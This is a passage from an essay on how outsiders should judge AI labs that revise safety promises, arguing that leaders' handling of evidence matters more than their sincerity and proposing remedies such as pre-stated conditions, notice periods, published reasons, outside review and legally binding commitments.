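The best reason to consider motive is that it helps predict what a lab will do next, but sincerity alone predicts less than people might expect. Suppose a lab promises to hold back its next model if a safety test fails, and keeping the promise would be expensive. Suppose also that a leader who updates on evidence would keep it 90 percent of the time, a motivated reasoner 50 percent, and someone who uses pretexts 40 percent. The observer in the earlier calculation, who ended with probabilities of 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07 for these three types, should expect the lab to keep its promise about 75 percent of the time.

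If she then learned that the leader was sincere, she could rule out only pretext, and her estimate would rise to about 77 percent. If she learned that the leader was updating, it would rise to 90 percent. With these invented figures, outsiders deciding whether to trust a lab should care much more about how its leaders handle evidence than about whether they are sincere.

Motive also matters because punishing every revision discourages honest ones. If a lab discovers that a test it promised to run is useless but expects critics to treat any change as a betrayal, it may keep running the test and neglect a better one. It may also make vaguer promises next time. Critics who want labs to respond to evidence need to leave them a way to do so without disgrace.

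Excusing everyone who is sincere would reward the kind of self-deception that von Hippel and Trivers described, because leaders would have a reason not to examine why they hold convenient beliefs. It is better to reduce blame only for leaders who took reasonable steps to check their own reasoning, and to expect labs to repair the damage from a broken promise even when their leaders are less to blame.

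### Remedies that need no verdict on sincerity

Labs can make promises that outsiders can hold them to without settling what anyone believed. The most useful step is to state in advance what would justify a change. A lab that promises outside testing could add that it will end the tests only if two evaluators it does not pay conclude that the tests no longer catch anything the lab's own tests miss. If the lab ends them without that finding, it has broken its promise, however sincere its leaders are. Once it has the finding, it can end them and no one will have grounds to call the change a betrayal.

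No list of conditions will cover everything, so a lab also needs a slower route, such as a notice period, for events it did not foresee. The lab would announce its plan to loosen a safety rule, say, 90 days ahead, giving employees time to object, customers time to switch and legislators time to ask questions. Only loosening would need notice, because a lab should be free to become stricter at once. OpenAI gave no such notice when it removed its military ban in January 2024. Required notice would also make it harder to dispute when somebody first knew of the change, the issue on which Musk lost.

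Published reasons are useful even if readers suspect they are pretexts. A good statement would set out the evidence for the change, the less drastic options the lab rejected, the strongest internal objection, and what the lab expected to gain financially. Readers could then check the lab's argument without guessing at its motive, and hold the lab to that argument later. A lab that relaxes its testing because a rival is only three months behind should have to explain itself if the gap grows to a year and it doesn't restore the tests. But lawyers may reduce such statements to phrases too vague to test.

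Outside review can reduce some of that vagueness, because a lab can show reviewers evidence it has good reasons not to publish. Reviewers could confirm that a safety report exists, that it supports the stated reason, and that the lab did not leave out a contrary report. The evaluators already working inside Anthropic could do this, but they would have to be free to publish disagreements, and the lab should not be able to replace them for doing so.

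A lab could withdraw any of the four remedies as easily as it withdrew the original promise. A voluntary notice period, for example, does little if the lab can abolish it overnight. To last, the rules have to be written into something the lab's leaders cannot change alone, such as a contract with customers, a corporate charter that requires a separate vote to amend, a condition agreed with an attorney general, or a law.

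Stricter terms would probably lead labs to promise less. That would be an improvement for some pledges, because people could stop relying on assurances the company was always free to drop. But it would be unacceptable for the most serious dangers, so lawmakers would have to set minimum requirements for those that apply whether or not a lab has promised anything.
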